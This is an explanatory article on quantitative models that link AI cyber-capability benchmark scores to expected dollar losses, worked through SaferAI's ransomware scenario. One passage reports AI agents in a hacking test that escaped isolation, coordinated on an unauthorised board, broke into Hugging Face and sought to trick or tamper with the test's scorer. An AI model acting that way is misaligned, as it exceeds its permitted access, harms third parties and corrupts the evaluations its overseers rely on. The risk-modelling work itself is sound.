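# Quantitative risk models linking AI cyber capability to expected harm

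## What the models estimate and why they were built

Quantitative risk models of AI-enabled cyberattacks estimate how much more damage attackers would do each year with an AI system of a given capability. Modellers combine evidence about the system, chiefly its test results, with evidence about attackers, victims and past losses to produce a range of annual losses in dollars. Nuclear power engineers have used models of this general kind since the 1970s, but the main examples for AI date from 2025 and 2026, and their estimates are still rough.

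AI companies already measure hacking ability. One common test is capture the flag, an exercise in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately weakened program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If criminals had the newer system, losses from cybercrime might nearly triple too, or they might hardly change, because an attack also needs somebody who wants to carry it out, a victim worth the trouble and many steps that the exercise leaves out. Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that it is hard to tell whether a weak result means that a system is safe, and just as hard to tell whether a strong one means that it is too dangerous.

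### Four factors

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes that definition from an international safety standard and distinguishes a hazard, which is a source of risk, from a harm, which is the damage that results. Here the hazard is an AI system's ability to help with an attack, and the harm is money lost. Counting only money is a simplification, because an attack on a hospital can kill people and the theft of state secrets does damage that isn't recorded as a financial loss. Modellers accept this because dollar losses can be added up across very different attacks, and because the other harms are harder to study without classified information.

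The quantity they most often report is the expected annual loss, the average yearly damage when each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. For one kind of attack, the formula is:

**expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success**

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from a general equation with three terms: how often a chain of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows. It splits the first term in two because AI could attract new attackers or lead existing ones to attack more often, and the total number of attacks would not distinguish between these effects.

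Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves.

| Risk factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 5% | 1.25 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| **Expected annual loss** | **$10 million** | **$21.6 million** | **2.16** |

The $10 million baseline is the estimated loss if attackers got no meaningful help from AI. The uplift is the change from that baseline, here a ratio of 2.16. The loss more than doubled, even though no single factor rose by more than a quarter, because the model multiplies the factors together.

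The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each step. If an attack has three steps, and attackers who reach each one get through it 50%, 40% and 20% of the time, the chance of success is the 4% in the table. An AI system that made the first step certain would double that chance, while one that made the last step certain would multiply it by five. The models break attacks into steps largely because the hardest step has the most room for improvement.

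Multiplying the averages of the four factors gives the true expected loss only if the factors vary independently. If the most skilled gangs succeed more often and steal more each time, the expected loss is higher than the product.

### The same average with a different tail

An expected loss of $10 million a year can describe very different situations. In the baseline above, attackers succeed about 20 times a year, and each success causes half a million dollars in losses. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the total in most years will be between $6 million and $14 million. A single attack that would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year has the same expected loss, but the actual loss is zero in 999 years out of 1,000.

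Sums of that size have a precedent. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya, a self-spreading program that Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide, and that a worst-case version could have caused something like $100 billion. Tail risk is the part of the risk that comes from rare but very large losses. A company can budget for the 20 small attacks but can't sensibly budget for rare, very large ones. Loss records are also little help in detecting a change in tail risk. If AI tripled the one-in-a-thousand chance, ten years without such an attack would still be 97% likely.

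For this reason, an average alone is a poor basis for a limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators in other industries, at least where deaths are at stake, more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single expected value. Murray and colleagues want their models to support both kinds of statement, which are easy to confuse. "We are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion" describes how sure the modellers are about an average. "There is a 10% chance that damage exceeds $1 billion this year" describes how likely an outcome is, and it can be true even if the average is well below $1 billion.

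### Capability thresholds

Most AI companies base their safety decisions on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the developer has committed to act regardless of the estimated harm. Capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold for cyber risk, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. The companies have largely settled on the same two abilities: giving people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a whole attack with no human involved.

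Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI does not release a system that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A system that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI first placed a system at Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026. The company had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is a substantial finding about ability, but it doesn't establish how much harm to expect, which could be an extra $50 million of damage a year or an extra $50 billion.

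The modellers' main complaint is that a threshold does not show how much a safeguard reduces harm. Touzet and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks, and many safeguards leave a system's capabilities unchanged but reduce the number of people who can use them. In the invented example, suppose identity checks keep out the 20 new attackers but do not affect the original 100. The expected loss falls from $21.6 million to $18 million, so the checks remove a little under a third of what AI had added. A developer with only a threshold knows it must add safeguards but has no unit for measuring whether it has added enough. OpenAI's framework calls for assessing how likely severe harm is once safeguards are in place, but whether they reduce the risk "sufficiently" remains a judgement that outsiders can't check against a number.

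They also object that thresholds treat capabilities in isolation. Suppose a system raises the chance of success at the second step in the example from 40% to 60%, and at the third from 20% to 30%. Either improvement alone multiplies the attackers' overall chance of success by 1.5, and together they multiply it by 2.25. A company that had resolved to act only when a single capability doubled the attackers' chances would clear the system, even though their chances had more than doubled. This objection is weaker against thresholds that cover an entire operation, as several now do. Meta, for example, starts from outcomes such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network.

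The published thresholds are also vaguely worded. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed them and found many undefined qualifiers, such as "meaningful" and "material". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that "significant" has the same problem. A few companies have tried using numbers. Magic, which develops AI for programming, included in its threshold a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of operators' productivity, but OpenAI later dropped the figure for unknown reasons.

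Jackson and colleagues also worry that many companies' frameworks compare a new system with AI that is already available. If five releases in a row each raised losses by 20%, each increase would look modest, but losses would end up about two and a half times as high as they began. A baseline without AI avoids this problem because it does not change with each release.

Still, companies have good reasons to prefer thresholds. A developer can run a test on its own computers before release and compare the result with last year's. Estimating losses, by contrast, requires panels of experts, a guess at the number of criminals, and disputed damage figures. Halstead and Righetti reviewed published estimates of the cost of past worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves) and judged many of them unreliable. Koessler and colleagues add that a company has a motive to produce a low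 risk estimate if its release depends on one.

Their advice in 2024 was to decide first how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds to make decisions. That still looks about right, and it gives risk models a larger role than it may seem to, because without some estimate of harm, nobody can explain why a threshold is set where it is rather than slightly higher or lower.

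### The nuclear precedent and the current efforts

The precedent modellers cite most often is nuclear power. Regulators there once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue instead that such accidents were improbable. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study, known as WASH-1400, that broke accidents into sequences of smaller failures, gave each failure a probability and combined them. Critics disputed the numbers, and in 1979 the Commission partly rejected the findings. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, developed from such minor events.

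The comparison with nuclear safety is limited because attackers adapt to defences, whereas pumps and valves fail at rates that engineers can count. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that few data exist on losses traceable to AI. The nuclear safety habit of writing down every assumption is still useful here, because it lets a critic dispute one number instead of the whole conclusion.

Three groups have done most of the quantitative risk modelling for AI and cyberattacks. SaferAI, the research organisation that developed the method Murray and colleagues describe, has built nine models of attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Halstead and Righetti work, examined one catastrophic kind of attack, the data-destroying worm, and concluded that AI could plausibly add billions of dollars a year to the damage. Jackson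 and colleagues, at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, propose using networks of linked probabilities to turn vague thresholds into measurable ones.

SaferAI's procedure is the most fully worked out. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of them one kind of attack defined by who attacks, whom they attack and how.
2. Break each scenario down into the four risk factors, and the chance of success into the steps of the attack.
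3. Estimate every factor for the baseline.
4. Pick risk indicators, which are measurable signs of AI capability such as the hardest benchmark task a system solves.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at a given level of the indicator.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random values for each uncertain quantity to obtain the range of possible totals.

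### A shared vocabulary for attacks and attackers

SaferAI borrows its attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The edition SaferAI used has 14 tactics, or attacker objectives: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence (keeping a foothold), privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions), defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement (spreading through a network), collection, command and control, exfiltration (taking data out) and impact (the damage itself). Under each tactic, the catalogue lists techniques, which are specific methods of achieving it. The order of the tactics is only a rough guide, since real attackers skip some and return to others.

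A model that covered only one or two tactics would miss much of what attackers already do with AI. In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the preceding year. Together, the account holders had used AI for all 14 tactics. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the study is evidence of the range of uses but provides little evidence of how common each one is.

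SaferAI and GovAI both classify attackers using a scale of operational capacity that researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, published in 2024. The scale runs from OC1 to OC5 and grades operations rather than attackers, since a powerful state can also run a cheap operation. The modellers label each attacker by the highest level it can reach. The numbers of attackers in the last column are rough estimates from GovAI's small survey of experts and forecasters.

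| Level | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Typical attacker | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hacker | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal group | 100–1,000 |
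| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The number of attackers can matter more than any other factor. By the estimates in the last column, there are about a hundred times as many OC2 attackers as OC3 attackers. If AI let even a tenth of the lone professionals at OC2 do what now takes an experienced team of ten, the number of people able to mount an OC3 operation would grow roughly elevenfold. Capability tests don't measure how many of them would want to.

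## Choosing attack scenarios and estimating losses without AI

SaferAI sorted possible attacks by attacker, target and method. It also considered the attacker's intent and the strength of the target's defences, but decided that both follow from those three.

The researchers classified attackers using RAND's five levels of operational capacity. They took targets from official US and British lists of critical sectors and sorted them into four groups: organisations with money or valuable data, such as banks and hospitals; organisations that interest foreign states, such as defence contractors; operators of industrial machinery, such as power and water companies; and transport and emergency services. They began their list of methods with seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service, that other researchers had drawn from real incidents. Cybersecurity experts helped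 extend that list because a label like phishing describes one step of an attack but not how the attacker profits from it.

Five levels and four groups of targets make 20 pairs even before attack methods are considered, so the modellers applied four filters. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past. They dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Finally, they removed near-duplicates, which left nine scenarios.

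| | Attackers | Targets | Method | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1, a lone amateur | Small and medium firms, regional banks | Phishing, then altering the payment details on a real invoice | Diverted payments |
| 2 | OC2, one to three people | Smaller holders of sensitive data, such as clinics and law firms | Entering with bought passwords and stealing data | Extortion |
| 3 | OC2, one to three people | Small and medium firms | Phishing emails that lead to password-stealing software | Selling access to other criminals |
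| 4 | OC3, a criminal group | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | Flooding online services with traffic | Disruption, sometimes a ransom |
| 5 | OC3, a criminal group | Firms with revenue of $10–50 million | Entering through a software flaw, then stealing and encrypting data | A ransom of about $100,000 |
| 6 | OC3, a criminal group | Firms with revenue of $250 million–$1 billion | As in 5 | A ransom of about $1 million |
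| 7 | OC4, a state body | A regional power company | Crossing from office computers to industrial controls | Local power cuts |
| 8 | OC4, a state body | A large power company serving several states | As in 7 | Power cuts costing billions |
| 9 | OC5, a leading state | Defence, government and communications bodies | Malware that keeps changing its form, then data theft | Espionage |

Scenarios 5 and 6 differ mainly in the size of the victim, as do 7 and 8. SaferAI paired them to see whether AI lets attackers move up to larger and better-defended targets. None of the nine scenarios covers transport or emergency services, even though these make up one of the four target groups.

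The realism filter is based on what attackers can do today, which AI might change. It excludes a hobbyist who could black out a town, even though many companies' capability thresholds are about novices gaining the ability to carry out sophisticated attacks. The filter for expected uplift kept only attacks that the modellers thought AI would help with, so the average uplift across the nine scenarios is probably higher than the average across all cybercrime.

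### Attacks outside the nine

The method works poorly for attacks that do not yet happen. SaferAI gives the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline numbers of such attackers and attempts are both zero, so multiplying them by a ratio still gives zero. A modeller would have to guess how many of these attackers AI would create, which is much harder than judging whether an existing number would grow by 20% or 50%. If nobody has thought of the attack, there are no steps to estimate either, and SaferAI accepts that such cases need a different kind of model.

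The nine scenarios also assume a human attacker, but in July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated with the research group Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that their most common reason for taking part was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

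This incident does not fit SaferAI's four factors. The number of attackers could be 700, one if the agents count as a single group, or zero if an attacker has to be a person. RAND's scale helps little because it grades operations by the people, time and money behind them. The agents weren't seeking a ransom or state secrets. The attack could not have happened without AI, so the baseline loss is zero and the whole loss is due to AI. The investigators did not estimate the damage because their agreement with OpenAI limited them to examining how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

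The gap is more in the choice of scenarios than in the underlying equation. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control over AI systems as well as misuse. The first term of their general equation is how often a chain of events begins, and a criminal does not have to start that chain. A modeller could count how many times a year companies run capable agents and estimate the chance that a run ends in a break-in, but none of the nine scenarios does this.

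### Why the nine totals do not add up

The sum of the nine expected losses would leave out most of the global cost of AI-enabled cyberattacks, because SaferAI repeatedly narrowed the scenarios to make the estimates more accurate. Scenario 5, for instance, covers about 10 criminal groups out of an estimated 700 individuals and groups that carry out ransomware attacks. It excludes groups that enter with stolen passwords, groups that steal data without encrypting it, and groups that attack firms of other sizes.

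Adding scenarios can also count the same loss twice. The criminals in scenario 3 do little damage themselves, because they sell access to others, so SaferAI included a rough estimate of the ransomware attacks that follow. A ransomware scenario that covered every way of gaining access would count those attacks again. SaferAI avoided this in scenario 5 by limiting the attackers to one way of gaining access, which made the scenario even narrower. The modellers suggest linking the scenarios in future, so that the output of one becomes an input to the next.

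This matters for anyone using the models to decide whether to release an AI system. Murray and colleagues argue that the scenarios must represent a large enough part of the risk to support such a decision. The nine scenarios are better treated as samples. If AI doubled losses in scenario 5, losses from similar ransomware attacks might roughly double too, but the dollar figure for scenario 5 would not indicate how large those other losses are.

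### Counting the attackers

SaferAI published the baseline for scenario 5, which involves ransomware, in full as an example. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Operators write the software and typically run the website where they publish stolen data. Affiliates break into companies, use the operator's software and give the operator about a fifth of any ransom. The attackers in scenario 5 are affiliates working in groups of about ten, with about $1 million in resources. They use double extortion, meaning they steal data as well as encrypting it, and threaten to publish it. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees and reasonable basic security.

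Nobody keeps a register of affiliates, so the modellers started from LockBit, once the most active operator, which had about 190 affiliates before police disrupted it in February 2024. They assumed that the three leading operators have 150 affiliates each and that five others have 50 each, for a total of 700, and then narrowed that number down.

| Who remains | Share kept | Number left |
|---|---|---|
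| All affiliates | – | 700 |
| Groups of about ten people | One third | 200 |
| Those that target firms of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Those that both steal and encrypt data | 40% | 32 |
| Those that enter through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

The starting number is the weakest. The modellers' own sources suggest that about 80 operators are active, but the calculation includes only eight. If the other 72 had five affiliates each, they would add 360 and raise the final count by half. The figure of 200 groups falls within GovAI's estimate of 100 to 1,000 attackers at OC3, but that range is wide enough to include almost any plausible number.

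Estimates of how often ransomware attacks involve double extortion vary widely. Three security companies found data theft in 83%, 93% and 96% of ransomware cases. Another source reported a second form of extortion in about 41% of attacks, and a survey by the security company Sophos found that data was stolen in only 30% of attacks that involved encryption. The modellers called the evidence unclear and used 40% as the most directly usable figure. Using 90% would have given them about 21 groups and doubled the estimated loss.

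The share is also changing. Clop, a gang that SaferAI cites as an example of double extortion against large firms, now often steals data without encrypting anything. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes the gang's fifth such campaign, in late 2025, which used a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's business software to steal data from many companies at once. These attacks often take place entirely outside the victim's own network, so several steps in scenario 5 do not occur. Coveware, which helps companies respond to ransomware, estimates that nearly a quarter of victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021, but argues that the approach has since become much less effective. If so, some gangs may go back to encryption, which would change the share again.

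For the low end of the range, the modellers assumed that 10% of affiliates are groups of this kind, that 25% of those attack firms of this size, and that 20% of those use double extortion, which leaves about one group. For the high end, they used 50%, 50% and 70%, which leaves about 40. Both calculations use the same figure of 700, which has the least evidence behind it, so the range doesn't reflect uncertainty about that figure.

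### Counting the attempts

In this model, an attempt begins when a group tries to exploit a particular vulnerable system it has already found by scanning the internet. Published counts often define attempts much more loosely. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. The modellers think about 3,000 people work as affiliates, so each would have had to make more than 160,000 attempts that year. This suggests the count includes every fraudulent email or automated scan.

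With no usable count, the modellers estimated the figure in three ways.

- From working time, they got about 150 attempts a year. They assumed that half of all attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days of one person's time, which they rounded up to five. If six members of the group work on attacks, they can make six attempts a week, which the modellers halved because a small group would struggle to coordinate that many.
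- From past successes, they got about 350. Court cases and victim counts suggested three or four successful attacks per person per year. If about 10% of attempts succeed, each person makes about 35 attempts, and a group of ten makes 350.
- From income, they got 400. A group that needs one paid ransom a month to stay together, with a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance that the victim then pays, has to make 12 ÷ (0.10 × 0.30) attempts.

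They settled on 200, giving most weight to working time, with a range from 75 to 500.

The estimates of 350 and 400 both assume a 10% chance of success, but the modellers' step-by-step estimate of that chance is 6.4%. With 6.4%, the two figures become about 550 and 625, both above the top of the published range. The records cover successful attacks, though imperfectly, so a modeller can estimate attempts by dividing successes by an assumed success rate. If the modeller later multiplies attempts by the same rate, it cancels out and doesn't affect the estimated loss, but using a different rate changes the loss by the ratio of the two.

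It is also unclear whether the records describe individuals or groups. LockBit had about 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three a year per affiliate across 190 affiliates. The modellers read that as three per person, but an affiliate can be a group of ten. Their final figures give each group about 13 successes a year (200 × 6.4%), about a third of what their per-person reading implies. If the records describe whole groups, 13 is two to four times too high. Two convicted LockBit affiliates each carried out at least 12 successful attacks in two or three years, which gives the per-person reading some support, but the people police catch may be unusually active.

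### The chance of success

SaferAI's modellers went through the 14 tactics in the MITRE catalogue and included a tactic only if failing at it could plausibly make the whole attack fail. They did not use an attack tree, a diagram security engineers often draw to show all the routes through a particular network, because no single network is typical of small and medium firms and experts would have to supply an unmanageable number of estimates.

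For scenario 5, that rule removed three steps. Persistence was removed because attackers who move fast can do without a lasting foothold. Defence evasion was removed because attackers evade defences throughout, so a failure would already lower their chances at other steps. Credential access was removed because it overlaps with privilege escalation. Reconnaissance and resource development stayed in, but with a 100% chance of success, because a group that fails at its preparations never starts an attempt. That failure would instead reduce the number of attempts in the model.

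The last column of the table follows the 2,000 attempts that 10 groups make in a year.

| Tactic | Most likely chance | Range | Attempts still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | – | 2,000 |
| Resource development | 100% | – | 2,000 |
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% | 1,200 |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% | 600 |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% | 420 |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% | 357 |
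| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% | 232 |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% | 209 |
| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% | 188 |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% | 160 |
| Impact | 80% | 60–90% | 128 |

The overall chance of success is the product of the nine uncertain steps:

**0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 6.4%**

Each probability assumes that the attackers have completed the earlier steps. For example, once they control an administrator's account, a small firm can do little to stop them looking around, so the estimate for discovery is 85%.

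Few of these numbers come from direct measurement. The modellers found detailed reports on software flaws but nothing on how often attempts to exploit them succeed. They therefore based the 60% for initial access on general reasoning, partly that attackers choose flaws they can exploit reliably. For execution, they weighed a report that about half of companies have advanced detection tools against the likelihood that a small firm has too few staff to respond to an alarm in time. They chose 50% and gave it a wide range. A specialist in AI and cybersecurity reviewed each of the nine models in full, and the modellers usually accepted the specialist's proposed changes. They acknowledge that a reviewer who starts from a finished model may stay too close to its numbers.

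A tactic can contain several techniques, and SaferAI splits it up only when that would improve the estimate. The techniques have to be essential to the scenario, and AI has to help with them to different degrees. The modellers leave a tactic whole if it nearly always succeeds or if they know too little about how the attackers would proceed, as with states. When they do split one, they combine its techniques in one of three ways:

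- AND means that the attacker needs every technique to succeed.
- OR means that one success is enough and the attacker can try them all.
- CHOICE means that one success is enough but the attacker can try only one.

Suppose two independent techniques work 50% and 40% of the time. Under AND, the attacker needs both to work, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Under OR, the attacker fails only if both fail, so the chance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 70%. Under CHOICE, the attacker tries only one, and the chance is 45% if attackers pick each equally often. The estimate therefore ranges from 20% to 70% on the same evidence, depending on whether a failed first try leaves time for another or sets off an alarm. In scenario 5, the modellers split only the impact tactic, separating file encryption from the demand for money.

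That split creates a risk of double counting. The chance that a victim pays, about 30%, could be counted as the last step of the attack or as part of the damage. SaferAI counted it as part of the damage. Counting it in both places would cut the estimated loss by 70%, to about $31 million, and would wrongly limit repair costs to victims who pay. Backups could also be counted twice, because a well-protected backup can stop attackers at lateral movement as well as at impact. The modellers say they adjusted for this, but a reader can't tell by how much.

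Requiring every step to succeed also makes the baseline too low in this scenario. If attackers encrypt a firm's computers but fail to steal any data, the model counts the attack as a failure and adds nothing to the loss, although the firm may face much the same repair bill. If attackers did not need to collect and remove data, 167 attempts a year would succeed instead of 128. SaferAI lists this all-or-nothing treatment among the model's limitations.

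### Damage and the total

The expected damage per successful attack is the expected ransom plus the cost of recovery. Sophos had published a typical ransom payment of $106,000 for firms of this size in 2025, which the modellers took to be a median. A few huge payments pull the mean far above the median, so the modellers multiplied the $106,000 by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier Sophos survey. This gave an estimated average ransom of $550,000 among firms that pay. If 30% of victims pay, the expected ransom is 0.30 × $550,000, or $165,000. Recovery, including lost business and staff time, adds $650,000, also from a Sophos survey, for a total of $815,000.

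Published figures differ widely. In the modellers' sources, the average ransom payment across firms of all sizes ranges from about $550,000 to $3.9 million. Sophos found that 56% of victims had paid to get their data back, nearly twice the 30% that the modellers adopted. This may be partly because Sophos asked companies about their most significant attack, which would raise both the payment rate and the costs. Sophos also sells security products, as do several of the modellers' other sources. The figures also change quickly. For firms with revenue of $10–50 million, the average recovery cost that Sophos reported a year earlier was $1.5 million, which would double the estimated loss if used instead.

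The published baseline rounds the damage down to $0.8 million:

**10 attackers × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

This estimate is the product of the most likely values. The expected annual loss is probably higher, because several of the ranges extend much further above the most likely value than below it. The next table shows how the estimate changes when one input at a time is set to each end of its published range and the others are held fixed.

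| Input | Range | Estimated annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1–40 | $10 million–$410 million |
| Attempts per attacker | 75–500 | $38 million–$256 million |
| Chance of success at execution | 20–90% | $41 million–$184 million |
| Chance of success at initial access | 25–90% | $43 million–$154 million |
| Recovery cost | $0.3–1.5 million | $60 million–$213 million |
| Expected ransom | $50,000–400,000 | $90 million–$134 million |

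The number of attackers alone changes the total by a factor of 40. This need not matter much for a ratio, because if AI doubles losses, it doubles them whether there is one group or 40. But the same doubling would add $10 million a year with one group and $410 million with 40, and a company or regulator needs the dollar amount to compare the harm with the cost of a safeguard.

### The check against ransom payments

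The modellers tested the baseline in two ways, first by checking whether the criminals' earnings were believable. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member, of which perhaps $150,000 would remain after the operator's share and other costs. That is several times the $30,000 salary they assumed for a security professional in Russia, so the work would be worth doing. They conceded that the income is low compared with the $1.9 million that one convicted LockBit affiliate extorted over about three years, or more than $600,000 a year.

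The modellers then compared the model with total ransom payments. In the model, ten groups with 100 members in total would collect about $20 million a year. The modellers think roughly 3,000 people work as affiliates, so if all affiliates earned about the same, they would collect 30 times as much, or $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, had put global ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million.

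Chainalysis later raised the $813 million estimate to $892 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, and traced about $820 million for 2025, which it expects to grow to $900 million. A separate US government count, which covers only cases that banks reported, shows $1.1 billion of payments in 2023 and less in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). Chainalysis also put 2023 payments above $1 billion, so the global total is probably the most reliable number in the exercise.

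The agreement between $600 million and $813 million could hide errors in the model that cancel out. The modellers' sources counted 600 to 800 successful ransomware attacks a month in early 2025, or at least 7,200 a year. If all 3,000 affiliates succeeded as often as those in scenario 5, there would be only about 3,800 a year. Dividing the $820 million for 2025 by 7,200 attacks gives about $114,000 per attack, well below the model's $165,000. This comparison is also rough, because gangs exaggerate and their victims vary in size, but it suggests that the model may underestimate the number of attacks and overestimate the ransom.

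The payment rate is a bigger problem. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites Chainalysis figures showing that 63.8% of victims paid in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. The model's 30% is close to the 2025 rate, but the check uses payments from 2024. With the 2024 rate, the same calculation gives about $1.3 billion, well above even the revised total. The median payment in 2025 was nearly $60,000, and multiplying it by five, as the modellers did with Sophos's figure, gives a mean of about $300,000 instead of $550,000.

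None of this tests the recovery costs, which make up 80% of the damage. Criminals receive ransoms in cryptocurrency that outsiders can trace, but the cost of rebuilding computers and losing two weeks of sales appears only in the victim's accounts. The check would give the same result whether the average recovery cost were $100,000 or $5 million.

### What "without AI" means

SaferAI's baseline assumes that attackers have, at most, AI that could not solve even the easiest task in the two hacking benchmarks the modellers use to measure capability. The modellers argue that their data roughly fit this baseline because most of the figures date from the previous two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in one of the benchmarks, and in February 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5% in the other.

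Those scores are low but not zero, and some important inputs are more recent than the argument suggests. The recovery cost and the ransom both come from a 2025 survey, and several of the attack counts cover early 2025. AI's effect on the baseline is probably small compared with the 40-fold uncertainty about the number of attackers. It will grow if the modellers update their data, because Anthropic's study of banned accounts found that attackers now use AI at every stage of an attack.

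Suppose AI already accounts for a fifth of the $102 million. The loss without AI would then be about $82 million, and if AI doubles it, the result is $163 million. Doubling the $102 million instead would give $204 million, which is too high because the baseline already includes some of AI's effect.

Keeping the old data avoids this error but creates another, because cybercrime also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Police broke up LockBit, and the share of victims who pay fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025. A baseline from 2023 would miss most of that fall, while one from 2026 would include both the fall and any effects of AI by then. To separate the two, modellers have to judge how cybercrime would have developed without AI, which will get harder as more attackers adopt AI and fewer remain for comparison. The published baseline combines figures from 2022 to 2025. Tying it to a single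 year and listing each later correction separately would at least let critics see which changes the modellers had attributed to AI.

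## Linking benchmark scores to steps of an attack

SaferAI's modellers estimate the effect of AI by asking experts what value each risk factor would have if attackers had a system that could solve a particular benchmark task and every easier one. This method needs a benchmark whose tasks are ranked by difficulty. The modellers also have to decide how far up the ranking a real system is before they can apply the experts' answers to it.

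### Choosing the benchmarks

The modellers looked for benchmarks that met five criteria:

- The best systems still fail many of the tasks. Once systems have saturated a benchmark, meaning that they solve nearly all of it, it can't distinguish today's AI from anything better.
- Other researchers use the benchmark and consider it sound.
- The tasks resemble steps of an attack and are as realistic as possible.
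- Scoring is fixed, so the same performance always earns the same score.
- The tasks have a usable order of difficulty, so that the hardest one a system solves can stand for its overall ability.

The researchers reviewed 24 benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the tasks were multiple-choice questions or because a language model graded the answers. They used Cybench and BountyBench for the first set of risk models.

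Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. Princeton's leaderboard describes the tasks as professional-level. They cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The benchmark lists how long the fastest human team took on each task, which was nearly 25 hours for the hardest.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on real flaws for which software makers had offered rewards, known as bug bounties. It turns each of 40 bounties from 25 systems into three kinds of task. In Detect, the AI has to find the flaw. In Exploit, it gets a description of the flaw and has to show that an attack works. In Patch, it has to repair the code. With up to three attempts per task, the best scores were 12.5% on Detect, 67.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch.

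SaferAI used only the Detect scores because it considered detection the hardest of the three and the most relevant to its scenarios. For scenario 5, the ransomware model, the Exploit score looks at least as relevant, because the attackers have already found a vulnerable system and often need help exploiting a known flaw rather than discovering a new one. In 2025, AI was already much better at exploiting known flaws than at discovering new ones.

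### Ranking the tasks

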